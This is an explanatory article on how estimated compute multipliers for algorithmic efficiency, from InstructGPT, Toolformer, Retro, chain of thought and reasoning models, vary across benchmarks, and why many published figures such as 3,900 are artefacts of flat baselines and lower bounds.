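# How estimated algorithmic efficiency gains differ across benchmarks and skills

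## What a compute multiplier for a single benchmark measures

In research on language models, algorithmic efficiency means how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. It has risen quickly since the early 2010s as training methods and training data have improved. Researchers usually state the gain as a multiplier. If the old method needs five times as much computation as the new one to reach the same result, the multiplier is 5.

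A technique's compute multiplier depends heavily on which benchmark is used to measure ability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed published techniques for improving finished models. For one technique, training on human demonstrations and preferences, they estimated a multiplier of over 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many other language tests. Some of that gap comes from how the multiplier is calculated rather than from the technique itself.

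### Compute, training stages and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4 (2023) is commonly estimated to have taken about 2 × 10^25.

Most training compute goes into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The model's average error in these predictions is called its loss. In post-training, developers train the model further on material chosen to shape how it behaves, such as examples of good answers. In the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, this later training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Their survey also covered techniques that need no training, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The post-training share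 has probably grown since. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that companies were hurrying to raise their spending on one newer form of post-training to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage. The baseline curve shows how scores rise with training compute across several models that lack the technique under study. The compute axis is usually marked in powers of ten, because each further gain in score tends to require multiplying compute rather than adding a fixed amount. In an illustrative example from Amodei, which uses money in place of compute, a model that costs $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An improvement with a multiplier of 2 shifts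 that curve so that a model scoring 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

Real curves are messier. Scores can level off as models grow, and on some tests they fall.

### The calculation

Davidson and colleagues call the multiplier the compute-equivalent gain, and they define it in four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C, and record its score.
2. Train a model with the new technique and the same compute C, and record its score.
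3. Find C′, the compute at which the old method would reach that new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A multiplier of 1 means the technique gave no gain, and a multiplier below 1 means it did harm. The models on the baseline curve should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split compute between model size and training text in the way that gives the best score. If the largest model on the curve was trained on too little text for its size, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the multiplier comes out too high.

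When the baseline curve is a straight line, the multiplier in step 3 is 10^(g/s), where g is the number of points the technique adds and s is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

In one of the survey's examples, OpenAI researchers had a model propose many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. Training the verifier on human checks of every reasoning step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Under the older procedure, the smaller of two models had scored 52%, and the larger, with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, had scored 72%. The 200-fold increase in compute therefore added 20 points, so the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

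Often too few models have been trained to draw a curve, so only a lower bound on the multiplier is available. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The multiplier on those tests is therefore over 20, by an unknown margin. This is why many of the survey's figures include the word "over".

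### When extra compute barely helps

Suppose a technique adds 10 points on each of two tests. The baseline curve is steep on the first test, where tenfold compute adds 20 points, and much flatter on the second, where it adds only 3.

| | Points from tenfold compute | Points from the technique | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep test | 20 | 10 | 10^0.5, about 3.2 |
| Flat test | 3 | 10 | 10^3.3, about 2,150 |

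The technique gained the same number of points on both tests. The multipliers, 3.2 and 2,150, differ only because the baseline curves differ in how much the score rises when compute is added without the technique. A multiplier can therefore be huge because extra compute barely raises the score on that test, even if the technique doesn't raise it much either.

A developer who had only the old method would need about 2,150 times the compute to gain those 10 points on the flat test, provided the line stayed straight that far. No sensible developer would pursue the points that way, and usually no models near that size exist to confirm the line. Davidson and colleagues give the same warning about their own estimates, and suspect that weak baselines of this kind explain some of their highest numbers. A multiplier is much easier to interpret when its author also reports the gain in points and the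 slope of the baseline.

The multiplier grows without limit as the slope of benchmark score against training compute approaches zero. Some tasks are impossible for an unaided model of any size. For example, a model without web access cannot look up today's news, however long it is trained. Davidson and colleagues did not calculate multipliers for many of the programs that let a model browse, run code or store notes, because comparing their benefit to that of more training compute would be meaningless.

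The formula fails when the baseline score falls as compute rises. The survey includes a second set of estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On Aqua, a mathematics test, the baseline score was lower for a model with 175 billion parameters than for one with 52 billion. The formula therefore gave a multiplier of 0.05, which would mean that the baseline could match chain-of-thought prompting with a twentieth of the compute. Yet the prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, and the survey rightly calls the estimate "meaningless".

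A curve may be flat because predicting more text teaches little of the skill, or because of a problem with the test, such as scores that are already near the maximum. The multiplier alone does not distinguish these cases.

### One technique and a year of progress

The multiplier of one technique is different from a yearly rate, which is the factor by which all improvements together reduce the compute needed for a fixed score in one year. Amodei wrote that companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and once in a while 10 times, and he guessed that all improvements combined were worth about 4 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

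Multiplying the gains from separate techniques does not reliably give their combined gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without a series of well-known improvements. They started from the LSTM, the network design that the Transformer replaced. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

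The same experiments show that a multiplier can change with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. As a result, a multiplier's yearly growth can depend on the baseline, which needs to be stated with any multiplier or rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

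A compute multiplier also needs a stated direction. The steps above find how much *more* compute the old method would need to match the new one, but a multiplier can also measure how much *less* the new method would need to match the old one. On the steep test, suppose the technique also makes a tenfold increase in compute add 25 points instead of 20. The old method still needs 3.2 times the compute to catch up, while the new method could match the old score with 2.5 times less compute. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid. The two definitions give the same multiplier only if the curves are parallel.

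In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more hardware or human researchers. Uncertainty about the yearly rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other inputs combined, and published estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. The model needs a rate for a fixed set of tasks, so if the rate varies a lot between tasks, the choice of tasks could decide the forecast.

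### What one number for every test assumes

Forecasters often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain and call the product effective compute. The research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this as a sideways shift of the line that relates compute to capability, and cautions that the picture is oversimplified. Using a single multiplier assumes that a technique is worth the same amount of extra compute on every test, whether it covers history, programming or long division.

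That is a strong assumption, and it can be tested. If the technique in the table were equivalent to 3.2 times the compute, it would have added only 1.5 points on the flat test, and if it were equivalent to 2,150 times the compute, it would have added about 67 points on the steep one. It added 10 points on both, so no single multiplier can describe its effect.

The assumption is most believable for pretraining changes that let a model learn more from each operation, since extra pretraining tends to raise scores on a wide range of tasks. It is hard to believe for a calculator, which helps Toolformer only with arithmetic, as Davidson and colleagues point out. For the same reason, they warn that a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Amodei uses a single scaling curve for most of an argument but concedes that its numbers are "a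 crude average that ignores a lot of details".

Cunningham and colleagues allow for uneven gains in their model. They separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy, and show that progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate even if progress in the broad ones does not.

### Measuring the spread

The spread is how much multipliers differ between benchmarks. Its simplest measure is the largest multiplier divided by the smallest, which is about 680 for the two tests in the table. This ratio depends only on the two most extreme results, and adding more tests cannot lower it.

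The alternative is a standard deviation in powers of ten, which is the standard deviation of the multipliers' base-10 logarithms. A value of 0.3 means that a typical multiplier is within about a factor of two of the middle, and a value of 1 means within a factor of ten.

In the second set of chain-of-thought estimates, the multipliers for the seven tests other than Aqua run from 1.2 to 2. The ratio of largest to smallest is 1.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so these tests nearly agree. Including the faulty Aqua figure raises the ratio to 40 and the standard deviation to about 0.5. Lower bounds are also a problem because a result of "over 20" doesn't provide an exact value for calculating either measure, and treating it as exactly 20 can misstate the spread.

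### Three explanations

Skills may really differ in how much they gain. A technique can teach a model to check its algebra without improving its knowledge of geography, and some skills may respond to extra pretraining much more than others. If this is the main cause of the differences between benchmarks, they should also appear on new tests of the same skills.

Developers may also target their training at particular tests, or at the kinds of task those tests contain. Epoch AI notes that training data has shifted from raw web text towards processed, often synthetic material aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well. It also raises the problem of models being "bench maxxed" to score highly in ways that do not carry over to real use, but guesses that this inflates estimates of progress only modestly, because models generalise to some extent. Gains from such targeting should shrink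 when the test's format or subject changes.

The remaining explanation is faulty measurement. Small errors in the scores can become large errors in the multiplier, because the multiplier grows exponentially with the score gain divided by the slope of the baseline curve. Some benchmark questions also leak into training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Repeated measurement should reduce random error, and newly written questions should remove the benefit of a leak.

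All three can be partly true of a single score. Suppose that of the 10 points gained on the flat test, 6 reflect real skill, 3 come from practice on similar questions and 1 comes from leaked answers. Removing the leaked point lowers the multiplier from 2,150 to 1,000, and removing the practice points as well lowers it to 100. On the steep test, the same two corrections together lower it from 3.2 to 2.

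## Multipliers calculated from published results

Davidson and colleagues based their 2023 survey on published results rather than new experiments. For each technique, they took scores from a single paper and, where the data allowed, calculated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

Most of the survey's figures are for GPT-3, other models of its generation and Google's PaLM (2022), and none is for a model newer than 2023. Its best-known figure comes from training models to follow instructions, which was already standard practice by 2023, so a developer today cannot get that gain again. The survey could safely exclude the compute used to train a technique from its multiplier when pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, the share given in Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but a similar survey today would have to include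 it.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Davidson and colleagues searched each paper for a small model that used the paper's technique and outscored a larger model that did not. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller one's is a lower bound on the multiplier. For example, GPT-3 came in several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to the number of parameters. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher when given a few solved examples than the version with 175 billion did when given none, so the multiplier for providing examples is over 26.

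If the small model narrowly lost, they used the same ratio as a rough estimate. If the paper included results for plain models of at least three sizes, they could fit a baseline curve instead. When several pairs of models gave different estimates on one benchmark, they normally kept the highest. The highest estimate is the most informative if every pair gives a true lower bound, but choosing it also favours pairs in which the small model scored well by chance.

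The table shows how far the results differ within single techniques.

| Technique | Low result | High result | Models behind the high result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | None on many language tests | Over 3,900 on following instructions | Product of two comparisons |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | None on questions in other languages | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 6.7 billion parameters against 175 billion |
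| Retrieval of stored text | Almost none on LAMBADA | 43 on Wikitext103 | 172 million against 7.5 billion |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 on two question-answering tests | Over 26 on SuperGLUE | 6.7 billion against 175 billion |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on GSM8K | Over 67 on letter concatenation | 8 billion against 540 billion |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of several words. Chain of thought gained less than 9 on some other mathematics tests.

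A lower bound cannot exceed the compute ratio between the largest plain model and the smallest enhanced one. The high results for Toolformer, retrieval and chain of thought are all at that limit. The figures of 43 for retrieval and 67 for chain of thought depend on which model sizes the researchers had, so they cannot be used to rank the two techniques. The true multipliers on those tests could be much higher, and the spread within each technique could be wider than the table shows.

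### What retrieval and tools added

Retrieval lets a model look up passages similar to the text it is predicting. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced a version called Retro. It also showed how to add Retro to a trained model by training new parameters that number fewer than 10% of the model's existing ones. On C4, a collection of web pages, two comparisons gave multipliers of 8 and 17. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, even the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it. Retrieval gave almost no gain on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, or on a set of news summaries.

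The Retro researchers expected the weak result on summaries, because a summary contains only information from the article in front of the model. They also warned that Wikitext103 overstates the method's benefit, since some of its text overlaps with the passages available for retrieval. In a separate experiment on Wikitext103, they measured perplexity, a form of the loss for which lower is better. It fell from 23.0 to 19.0 when the model could search Wikipedia, and to 3.9 when it could search a database over 400 times larger. They attributed part of that drop to overlap. Models trained with retrieval also did better on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete, so overlap can't explain all of the benefit.

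The effect of tools is easier to separate from other effects in Toolformer's results, because *Toolformer* (2023) also reports the model's scores with the tools switched off. The model was built on GPT-J, which had different developers and training text from GPT-3. The larger plain model in the last column is GPT-3, except on Web Questions, where it is OPT (66 billion parameters).

| Test | Plain GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | Larger plain model |
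|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS (arithmetic problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| MLQA (questions in German) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| DATESET (dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer scored well above GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge when it could use its tools, but below GPT-3 when they were disabled, so its advantage came from the tools.

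The multiplier for question answering is less clear. Davidson and colleagues put it at over 7 because Toolformer beat OPT, which used about 7 times as much compute. But even with its tools turned off, Toolformer beat OPT on all three question-answering tests, and plain GPT-J came close to OPT or beat it, so the bound would have been the same if the tools had added nothing.

The multilingual test shows how misleading a comparison between model families can be. Plain GPT-J outscored GPT-3 in all six languages, mostly because GPT-3 failed to answer in English as instructed. Applying the method mechanically would give plain GPT-J a multiplier of over 20, even though no technique had been added to it. Davidson and colleagues avoided this error and recorded no gain for Toolformer, which beat plain GPT-J in only three of the six languages. But the translation tool itself improved scores in every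 language. The extra training that taught Toolformer to use tools had lowered some of the scores, so "no gain" combines the benefit of the tool with the harm from the training.

DATESET has a different problem. Its questions, such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, require today's date, which a plain model cannot know. Davidson and colleagues warn about such tasks but still include questions about time among the results that support "over 20". Toolformer also scored higher on their other test of questions about time, 16.3 to 15.5, where it hardly used its calendar.

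### How the figure of 3,900 arose

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what users ask. The models learned to imitate good answers written by contractors. Contractors also ranked competing answers, and the researchers used these rankings for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. The researchers judged the finished models, called InstructGPT, mainly by how often contractors preferred their answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

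Davidson and colleagues compared each step with the effect of greater size:

- A well-chosen prompt helped plain GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did.
- Training on demonstrations added a further gain, larger than that from a 30-fold increase.
- Reinforcement learning added another, larger than that from a 130-fold increase.

They left out the prompt and multiplied the factors for the two kinds of training: 30 × 130 = 3,900.

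Both factors match ratios between the sizes of the available models. The largest model had about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest and about 30 times as many as the middle one. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so these are also the ratios of their training compute.

Ouyang and colleagues observed that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a good prompt. This supports a multiplier of over 130. The experiment could not support a stronger claim, because no plain model in it had more than about 130 times the compute of the smallest. The remaining factor of 30 is an extrapolation. It assumes that demonstrations, which gave a smaller model a multiplier of 30, would give the largest model the same multiplier. Checking this would have required a plain model with about 30 times GPT-3's compute, or roughly 10^25 FLOP.

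The result also depends on which steps are multiplied. Including the prompt would raise it to about 500,000. A footnote to the same passage multiplies 4, roughly the size ratio between the middle and smallest models, by 130 to get 520. The survey does not reconcile this with 3,900. Elsewhere in the survey, Davidson and colleagues say that the combined multiplier for several techniques is unlikely to be as high as the product of their separate multipliers.

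They also call the preference measure "overly optimistic", because the reinforcement learning trained the model directly to please human judges. Ouyang and colleagues worried that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The small model's win therefore seems solid, and "over 130" is a fair description of it, but the figure of 3,900 should not be used as a measurement.

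### Tests on which size hardly helps

InstructGPT's other high multiplier, over 130, comes from TruthfulQA and two summarization tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Plain GPT-3 gave truthful answers 31.2% of the time with 1.3 billion parameters and 28.4% with 175 billion, so the larger model was slightly less truthful.

On this TruthfulQA measure, the smallest InstructGPT scored 29.7%, which is higher than the largest GPT-3 but lower than the plain model of the same size (31.2%). Because it beat the largest GPT-3, its multiplier is over 130. The method can therefore produce an enormous multiplier even when the technique lowered the score. On a stricter measure that requires answers to be informative as well as true, InstructGPT scored 28.5%, higher than both the plain model of its size (19.3%) and the largest GPT-3 (25.1%). The survey's multiplier for WebGPT,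 a version of GPT-3 that browses the web, is over 220 and also comes from TruthfulQA.

On summaries of news articles, 130 times the compute raised GPT-3's score only from 0.182 to 0.196, while the smallest InstructGPT reached 0.214, so the lower bound is again 130. Extending a straight line through the two GPT-3 scores would give a multiplier of about 70,000, because the scores rise so little with compute. The other summarizing test uses Reddit posts, but Ouyang and colleagues list the same scores for every model as on the news articles. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the evidence for "over 130" may come from two tests rather than three.

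The "no gain" results include some losses. DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Without solved examples in the prompt, the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2, below even the smallest plain GPT-3 (17.7). By the survey's logic, this is a multiplier below 1/130. With examples in the prompt, the loss was much smaller. The largest InstructGPT scored 33.3, between the plain models with 6 billion parameters (30.1) and 175 billion (35.3).

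### Lines through two points

Lower bounds are based on comparisons between existing models, but the survey's estimate for LATS is not. LATS is a program that has a language model try out several courses of action, judge how promising each one is and reflect on its failures. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, LATS scored 71, while a simpler program called ReAct scored 32.

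To convert this 39-point gain into compute, Davidson and colleagues used another paper, in which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with ordinary prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, then a 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.

OpenAI has not disclosed the compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the multiplier is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. A 12-point gap between the models would give a multiplier of about 1,800, and an 18-point gap would give about 150. If GPT-4 had used 5 times the compute of GPT-3.5 instead of 10, the multiplier would be 66, and with 20 times it would be 2,400. The slope was also measured with plain prompting, while the gain was measured against another agent program. Davidson and colleagues call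 the estimate "very uncertain" and leave it out of their summary table. Under their own rules, a line should be fitted to at least three sizes of model.

Adding data points does not always make a fit reliable. A straight-line fit gave a multiplier of 1.2 million on one test for a model that was trained on cleaned mathematical papers and used majority voting to choose among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues concede that some estimates of this kind look implausible.

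On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 running LATS beat GPT-4, so the multiplier is over 10. However, LATS used about 80 times as much computation to answer each question, which the multiplier leaves out because it counts only training. Chain of thought increases the computation per answer by up to 10 times, while instruction training and Toolformer add almost none. Two techniques with the same multiplier can therefore need very different amounts of computation to answer a question.

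### Selection and uneven training

Researchers who invent a technique choose the tests for it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that these researchers favour tests on which the technique does especially well, and that they are more likely to compare it with larger models when the comparison is flattering. For some papers, Davidson and colleagues' survey reports multipliers only for the tasks they thought most representative. They specify that the typical gain of 5 to 30 times is "for relevant benchmarks".

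This kind of selection inflates the typical multiplier more than it distorts the spread, because the original papers also reported failures. The low results in the first table come from researchers who had good reason to prefer high ones. Ouyang and colleagues listed the tests on which InstructGPT got worse and tried to fix the declines. The Retro researchers found no benefit on a set of mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

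Uneven training of the baseline models also biases the estimates. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, which inflated the multipliers for chain of thought. The second set of chain-of-thought estimates, nearly all between 1.2 and 2, came from models that were probably better trained. Better baselines only partly explain the lower figures, because the second set of tests also contained less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where chain of thought helps most.

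The gain from chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the model and on who writes the prompts, so a single multiplier is incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the survey's higher estimates, reports that the method lowers the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On a task about tracking coin flips, ordinary prompting scored 50%, while chain-of-thought prompts scored 99.6% when one person wrote them and 71.4% when another did, a difference larger than many of the gains in the survey.

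Davidson and colleagues accept that their individual estimates are noisy but argue that together they show how much a typical technique helps. Pooling the estimates cancels random errors but not systematic ones. Flat baselines, undertrained large models and favourable choices of test all push the estimates up, while the limited range of model sizes pushes them down by an unknown amount. Comparisons within one paper are more trustworthy than the average across papers because they hold the technique and usually the models fixed. They show that one technique can help a model beat another 130 times larger on one test but harm its performance on a different test, though not whether the multipliers on those tests differ by a factor of a hundred or of many thousands.

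### Later use of the measure

Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* built on the 2023 figures, using the same measure to estimate what future techniques might add. They warned that the work contained a lot of guesswork and said it was meant as background for experiments. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls the measure a standard way to quantify algorithmic innovations and applies it to newer models. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute rather than a single number.

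None of these recalculates the figure of 3,900. Doing so properly would require plain and enhanced models from one family, each trained with the best balance of size and text and tested on benchmarks chosen in advance, as Davidson and colleagues recommended. Two years later, in a November 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate over self-accelerating AI research relied on data about algorithmic progress that was "shakier than most people realize" and that experiments were the best way to improve it.

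## Multipliers for reasoning training on different benchmarks

Reasoning training teaches a language model to work through a problem at length before answering. The developer has a pretrained model write long chains of thought and uses reinforcement learning to reward the chains that end in a correct answer. This training changes the model so that it can make good use of a much longer chain than with chain-of-thought prompting, which only asks the model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

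Reasoning models receive extra training and use more compute for each answer, but a compute multiplier counts only the training compute. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so by this measure the improvement required very little extra compute.

### Fitting a curve to a family of models

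Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the lowest and highest scores, to the scores and pretraining compute of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then calculated the multiplier from this curve.

When scores follow a sigmoid in log compute, the multiplier implied by a given gain depends on the starting score. If tenfold compute raises a score from 50% to 75% on a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the next tenfold raises it only to 90%. A 15-point gain from 75% therefore gives the same multiplier as a 25-point gain from 50%.

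On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the multiplier for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests: MATH level 5, which contains school competition problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which contains practice papers for a harder competition. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across models and tests, the multipliers ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, its multiplier was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

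The model pairings are partly guesswork. Ho and Berg compared o3 with GPT-4o, but OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1. The Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points to fit a curve.

The curve can also bias the multiplier. Newer models in a family usually have both more compute and better pretraining methods, so some of the benefit of those methods appears in the curve as a benefit of compute. This makes the curve too steep and the multiplier too low, a risk that Ho and Berg acknowledge. The multiplier can also be too high if the base model already scores above the curve, because that existing advantage then counts as part of the gain from reasoning.

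### Checkable answers

To see how widely reasoning helped, Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had results for both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. These are differences in score rather than multipliers.

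Reasoning models barely exceeded the earlier trend on Lech Mazur's Writing, a creative fiction test, or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. OpenAI also reported minimal gains from o1-preview over GPT-4o in personal writing and editing.

Ho and Berg's main explanation is that some answers are easier to check than others. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works, millions of times. Judging whether a story is engaging is slower and less reliable. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming, and the effect of that effort is hard to separate from the effect of checkable answers.

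GeoBench doesn't fit the explanation well, because a program can easily compute the distance between the guessed and true locations. Ho and Berg suspect that the models' ability to interpret images limits their performance there, and that developers have trained them less for this task. *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional chart reading, similarly argues that a model that has misread a chart cannot fix the error by reasoning further from the misreading.

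Yet reasoning does help on some visual tests. *PointerBench* (2026) measures how precisely models can locate items on a computer screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.6% with reasoning disabled and 70.8% with low reasoning, while Qwen3.6 Flash did not improve with reasoning. Gains also vary across open-ended tasks. On AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open questions, o1 and o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. Whether a task's answers can be checked therefore predicts where gains will be largest better than it predicts where they will be absent.

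It also doesn't explain why the GPT models had larger multipliers on Mock AIME than on MATH while the Claude models had larger multipliers on MATH, since both mathematics tests have checkable answers. The difference may be random error, because each curve is based on few models. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained on different kinds of problems.

The slopes of the baseline curves also matter here. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) reports that the same Claude models gained 34 points on MATH and 49 on Mock AIME. Claude gained more points on Mock AIME, even though its multiplier was higher on MATH. Such a reversal is weak evidence that one laboratory's training suits one test better.

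### Computation spent on each answer

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched off. They found that the two contributed about equally. Because the two effects multiply, a total multiplier of 10 would mean about 3.2 from each.

However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, even with extended thinking off. To correct for this, Ord plotted the scores of the different versions of 3.7 Sonnet against the length of their answers and drew a line through them. The line's height above 3.5 Sonnet's score, at 3.5 Sonnet's answer length, is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

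| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The gain at equal length varies by only 5 points between benchmarks, while the gain from longer answers varies by 30. GPQA Diamond has the largest gain at equal length but the smallest total gain. This suggests that total gains differ mostly because longer answers help more on some benchmarks than on others.

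That conclusion rests on one pair of models and three tests. Ord concedes that a straight line fits poorly near the lowest possible score, which affects Mock AIME most, but reports that longer answers still account for the larger share when a sigmoid is used. The two columns are also not fully independent, because the training taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long. 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little if allowed the same length.

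Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises the separate objection that a model completing longer tasks will naturally use more computation, just as a person would need more hours. Redwood would therefore count a gain as coming from extra answering computation only if the model's cost rises relative to a human's cost for the same work. This objection matters most for tests that contain long projects, and less for a fixed set of competition problems, where the human cost is the same for both models.

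The UK's AI Security Institute has measured more directly how much models gain from using more computation when answering. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, its score.

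The token allowances grew by very different factors, so the raw gains are hard to compare. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the token allowance.

| Test | Usual and extended allowance (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
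| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks unresponsive in the raw figures only because its allowance grew by less than 50%. All six models were still improving on it at the largest allowance. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

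Software engineering work is easy to check, but SWE-Bench Pro showed little gain. Models may already get most of the benefit from the many tokens evaluators allow on that test. McFadyen and colleagues think the gain depends on whether a task lets a model search, revise and test its work productively, rather than on its subject alone. They also warn that a flat result may be due to their procedure. On HealthBench, for example, longer single attempts hardly helped, but splitting the same number of tokens among ten independent attempts and keeping the best raised the success rate from 50% to 78%.

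A multiplier for a reasoning model is therefore incomplete without the answering allowance. A larger allowance can raise the same model's multiplier on the same questions, and the increase will be much greater on some benchmarks than on others.

### An experiment with matched training data

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came closer by using distillation, which trains small models to imitate a large one. The large model answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. Models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, then learned from either the full reasoning or the plain answers.

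Their results can be turned into multipliers for model size. The table estimates how large a model trained on plain answers would have to be to match a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, when both are trained on general material. The estimates interpolate between the sizes tested.

| Kind of test | Plain answers | Reasoning | Size multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 | 55.4 | Over 4.7 |
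| General, open-ended | 52.2 | 64.7 | About 4.2 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.9 | About 3.5 |
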